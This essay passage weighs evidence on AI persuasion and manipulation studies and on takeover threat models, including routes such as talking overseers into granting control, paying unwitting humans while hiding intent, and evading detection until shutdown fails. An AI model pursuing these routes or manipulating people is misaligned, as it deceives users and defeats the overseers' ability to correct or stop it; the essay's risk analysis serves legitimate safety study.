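An AI without a body or legal rights would need people to do things for it, so its skill at persuasion matters. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because earlier persuasion tests hardly involved it. In one study of dangerous capabilities, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

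Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that advances in AI can improve human performance too. A fair test would therefore let the human persuaders use at least simple tools. It would also have to measure manipulation, because someone who wants people to harm themselves will usually need it, but most experiments measure ordinary argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that the person can endorse.

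### Paid persuaders and champion debaters

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with an adviser, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker followed the advice. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

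People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% on questions where a person tried to mislead them and to 55% where Claude did. Honest advice from Claude also helped more than honest advice from a person. On the first question, Claude was about 13 percentage points better than human advisers at getting people to follow its advice, but this lead shrank by roughly one point per question. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers, they followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. Trust in human advisers did not fall in this way. An AI that has to deceive the same people repeatedly may therefore lose much of its advantage.

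The human advisers in that experiment were untrained members of the public. Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders had given conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the conflict largely to differences in context. Much larger experiments have since shown what makes AI persuasive and how it compares with experts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, who had nothing at stake except their opinions. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring messages to individuals mattered less. The successful methods worked by packing more information into the conversation,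 but they also made the models less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and human experts persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
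|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points higher. In the main comparison, no layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

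The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

This result only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They consider speed irrelevant to most tasks, but it accounted for nearly all of the AI's advantage in this one. The tie at equal speed fits their belief that people are already close to the limit, though the AI and the debaters could also both be far below it. The researchers had disabled pasting, so the debaters had to type everything during the conversation. A team with a file of prepared arguments might have closed part of the gap.

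An AI's lead from writing more cannot grow much further in a conversation of this kind. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,760 words. A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so they could read at most 3,400 words in 14 minutes, not quite twice as many. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about four points, so a further doubling might add two or three. To gain much more, an AI would need better arguments, more time with each person or a different kind of influence.

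### From opinions to actions

A takeover would require changing what people do, which is harder than changing what they say. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that success at changing attitudes was correlated with success at changing behaviour, so tests of opinion may be a poor guide to which AIs could get people to act.

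In the last part of the contest with experts, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p. The participants gave up real money, but at most £1, and many people are glad to support a children's charity.

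Most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people from the policy debates again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI no longer had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. Such short-lived influence could still decide a vote held the next day, but a conspiracy that needed someone's help for years would have to keep persuading that person.

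The chatbots that people use every day have far more time to influence them, but fewer good opportunities to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which may have been due to chance, and the open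 argument had an effect of about 21 points.

The subject never came up for 40% of the people whose chatbots had the secret instruction, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the others was

0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still only about a sixth of the effect of one open argument. Passing remarks evidently persuade less than a sustained case does, and some of their effect may have faded before the final survey.

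A shift of one percentage point can still matter, since margins of less than a point in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 American presidential election. But few people have firm views on basic income, while many have them on a famous candidate, so a chatbot would probably move fewer votes for or against the candidate. A company that tried this on millions of users would also risk someone discovering its instruction to the chatbot.

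Unlike ordinary users, the people who oversee an AI talk to it often and have reason to discuss its plans and behaviour. An AI that wanted more access could therefore argue for it without waiting for an opening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Hackenburg and colleagues both warn that AI could use persuasion or manipulation to escape oversight. An engineer with a checklist, colleagues and a duty to be suspicious may be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but none of these experiments tested such a person.

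### Whether anyone has tested the prediction

None of these studies tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they stated it. A proper test would compare an AI with trained human persuaders at getting people to do something that clearly harms them. The quiz involved real losses, but its human persuaders were untrained. The debaters were excellent persuaders, but nothing was at stake. The fundraising study used professionals, but the cause was good and participants could lose at most £1. These results make the prediction less likely, since AI led in every comparison, but they do not refute it.

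Researchers cannot easily test how well AI manipulates people when the harm is real. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who discussed public policy, money or health with a Google DeepMind model that had a hidden goal. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, including small financial commitments. But the researchers compared it with printed information, not human manipulators, and ruled out causing real harm as unethical. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that Sabour and colleagues found AI agents with hidden aims could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional choices, even without instructions about which tactics to use.

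Criminals already talk people into ruining themselves. Americans reported more than $16 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, and fake investments were the largest category. Comparing human and AI fraudsters would come close to testing the prediction, but only criminals could supply the data.

How much persuasive skill a plot needs depends on what happens when persuasion fails. Suppose an AI needs one accomplice, and one in a hundred of the people who refuse reports the request. If a share a of people would agree, its chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports it is

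a / (a + 0.01 × (1 − a))

If one person in 10,000 would agree, this is about 1%, and an AI twice as persuasive would raise it only to 2%. If one in ten would agree, it is 92%. An advantage like those in the experiments would therefore rarely be enough for a plot to succeed if almost everyone would refuse to join it. Knowing beforehand who would agree could help far more.

An AI might also avoid the problem by paying people. A courier who delivers a package for a fair price is acting in his own interest as far as he knows. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, an AI that has money and can hide its purpose could still get people to do much of what it needs.

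### Skill against a head start

A new AI would start with much less money and fewer weapons than its opponents. Handicap games of chess show how far skill can make up for such a disadvantage. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different head start in each, such as a pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. More recently, versions of the program Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which players usually value at three pawns. Without a queen, usually valued at nine pawns, they can still beat many club players, but a grandmaster with time to think should win almost every game.

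The best chess programs would score about 99% against the best people from an equal start. In fast games, that lead roughly makes up for a missing knight, but falls far short of making up for a missing queen. A program missing a knight would lose to perfect play, so it depends on its opponent making mistakes. The handicap versions of Leela therefore aim for complicated positions where people tend to go wrong. An ordinary program assumes perfect replies, which makes it worse at setting such traps.

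Military theory gives a similar warning about open conflict. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. The fighting strength of a force is then

quality of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

A force outnumbered three to one needs fighters nine times as effective to have an even chance. If it is outnumbered 100 to one, it needs fighters 10,000 times as effective. Real battles fit the formula poorly, but it suggests that an AI with few resources would be foolish to attack before it had more.

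Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed a large part of the city's population. Cortés waited for a better moment and recruited from the other side, which chess does not allow. Steel and disease contributed more than intelligence did, so this is weak evidence about a clever AI. But it does show that a small group can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions, which would not show up in a count of each side's starting resources.

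A handicap game also begins with both players knowing that they are opponents. People might give an AI money, computers and authority because it was useful to them, and it would then no longer be starting with few pieces. But the people running a computer can cut off its power, which no chess player can do to an opponent. We can therefore learn more from the handicap results about a conflict that has already started than about how an AI would get into a position to start one.

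### Whether long-term goals reward intelligence less

Barak and Edelman's doubts about an all-AI company come from an argument about how far ahead a planner must look. If a goal is days or weeks away, a planner can model the situation in detail, and extra intelligence keeps improving the plan. If it is years away, the details become unpredictable and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Extra intelligence is therefore most useful for short tasks, where people can get it from AI tools that have no long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman conclude that people with such tools could compete with an AI that planned for the long term, in business or in a struggle for power.

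AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) partly accepts this argument, agreeing that intelligence has diminishing returns where the future is chaotic. But performing as well as possible may still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use. How far ahead an event is also doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to predict, since eclipses can be predicted many years ahead while a pinball's path soon becomes unpredictable.

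The same analysis offers another explanation for the Swedish test scores, in which chief executives did worse than doctors. If companies choose executives partly for charm, and few candidates have both great charm and great intelligence, executives will score lower on average even if intelligence is just as useful in their job. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could match a superintelligence. It thinks the argument shows that the gap is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

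Another objection is that an AI can have a long-term goal without making long-term predictions. Money, knowledge and allies are useful in almost any future, so an AI could collect them now and decide later how to use them. Barak and Edelman can reply that the human-led firm can do the same with equally good tools. The outcome then depends on how much the firm loses by keeping people in charge. If a manager takes a day to approve a decision that a rival makes in a minute, the delay will ruin a trading firm but hardly affect a company building a power station. And if the manager cannot judge the plan, waiting for approval delays the decision without improving it.

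The human-led firm also needs tools that serve its interests. In the quiz, people followed Claude's false advice 46% of the time even though they knew it might be false. A manager whose AI adviser gave advice that secretly favoured the rival could do worse than one with no adviser. Barak and Edelman's conclusion is therefore more reassuring if people can check their tools' short-term work, for example by testing a program or comparing advice from unrelated systems.

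The coached debaters could practise with AI beforehand but could not consult it during the conversations, so their losses do not show that people with AI's help would still lose to AI. A fair test of Barak and Edelman's claim would let people use AI throughout, in a contest long enough for strategy to matter.

### Plots that need an exact prediction

Some stories about superintelligence require impossible foresight. AI Impacts retells one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice. The changed tone affects the next person the listener meets, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. No mind could plan this, because the chain passes through too many unpredictable people and accidents. AI Impacts admits that few people worried about AI rely on such a story.

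Chaos also threatens the idea that an AI could simulate a person's brain, try out thousands of sentences on the simulation and choose the one that worked best. AI Impacts reports that errors in chaotic networks of neurons typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. If it took exactly one second, and the simulation began with an error of one part in a billion, the error would be as large as the signal after

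ln(10^9) ≈ 21 seconds

which is much shorter than most conversations. An AI that threatened to torture perfect copies of its listener would have the same difficulty in making them.

But persuasion can work without a copy of anyone's brain. The models in the political experiments persuaded strangers with facts and arguments, and tailoring the message to the individual added little. A salesperson can't predict a customer's exact words either, but can respond to them. AI Impacts suggests estimating the ceiling on persuasion from the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, and guesses that the ceiling is fairly low. That evidence would be more useful than a calculation about neurons, although it could only show what people have managed so far.

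### Takeover without superhuman foresight

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that limits on reasoning make takeover scenarios implausible. An AI that set out to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software faults and every living person. It would also have to work out how its remedies interacted. Replacing wood with metal, for example, would stop termites but allow rust. Heylighen says that even a computer made from all the matter in the universe could not finish such a list.

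This argument is not enough to support Heylighen's conclusion. Nobody who has seized power in a country had a complete list of obstacles. They dealt with the likely ones first and improvised when others appeared. The argument rules out an AI that insists on a perfect plan, but such an AI would plan poorly anyway. Heylighen also argues that current AI has no drive to survive or dominate, because it did not evolve as living things did. If that is right, it is a much stronger reason for calm than diminishing returns, but it concerns AI's goals rather than its abilities. Heylighen accepts that AI agents able to copy themselves without human help could evolve dangerous goals.

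Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, presents a scenario that needs no superintelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. If training took 10^30 operations over a year and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, the computers could run

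10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million copies

which is nearly twice the number of workers in the United States. Karnofsky argues that such a population could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons, and that if its members worked together against people, they could win.

A ceiling at the human level would not prevent this, because no copy would need to be cleverer than a person, but other things might. Defenders could run copies too, and in Lanchester's formula the side with more of them would have a large advantage. Identical copies also share their weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one copy of an AI might fool all of them. An amateur who learned one trick from an attacking program could beat a superhuman Go program repeatedly. Karnofsky's scenario also requires the copies to cooperate without people noticing, and numbers alone do not ensure that.

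Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rely more on intelligence above the human level in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current methods would give a superintelligence goals that nobody intended, and that it would defeat humanity in pursuing them. Yudkowsky often compares this to playing a far stronger chess program, which people can predict will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is fair when the two sides start equal, but a program that starts without its queen might not win. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could invent technology that people have not imagined, just as the Aztecs had not imagined European guns. This depends on how much intelligence above the human level would help in science and engineering, where the evidence for a low ceiling is weakest, and on how quickly the AI could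 do the necessary experiments.

| Route to power | What the AI would need | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a long chain of accidents | Exact predictions of many people | Chaos |
| Talking its overseers into giving it control | Strong persuasion that lasts | Suspicion, several people checking, fading effects |
| Running a vast number of human-level copies | Computers, cooperation and shared goals | Loss of access to computers, opposing AIs, shared weaknesses |
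| Inventing a decisive weapon | Superhuman research | Slow experiments, lack of laboratories and materials |

Only the first route depends on a prediction that chaos makes impossible. An AI on any of the other routes could take a step, look at the result and choose its next step, as a card counter does in blackjack. In Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story, an AI escapes its company's control and gathers money and human helpers before attempting anything decisive. Early failures would barely set such an AI back as long as nobody realised what it was doing.

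That condition is a serious problem for a gradual takeover. The AI can repeat a failed investment, but it may get no second attempt after people discover its purpose. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the AI were ten times better at hiding, with a 0.2% risk at each step, its chance would be about 90%. If better monitoring raised the risk to 10% a step, its chance would fall to about one in 200. But an alarm at step 40 helps much less than one at step 4, because by step 40 the AI may have enough money, computers and helpers to survive when people try to shut it down.
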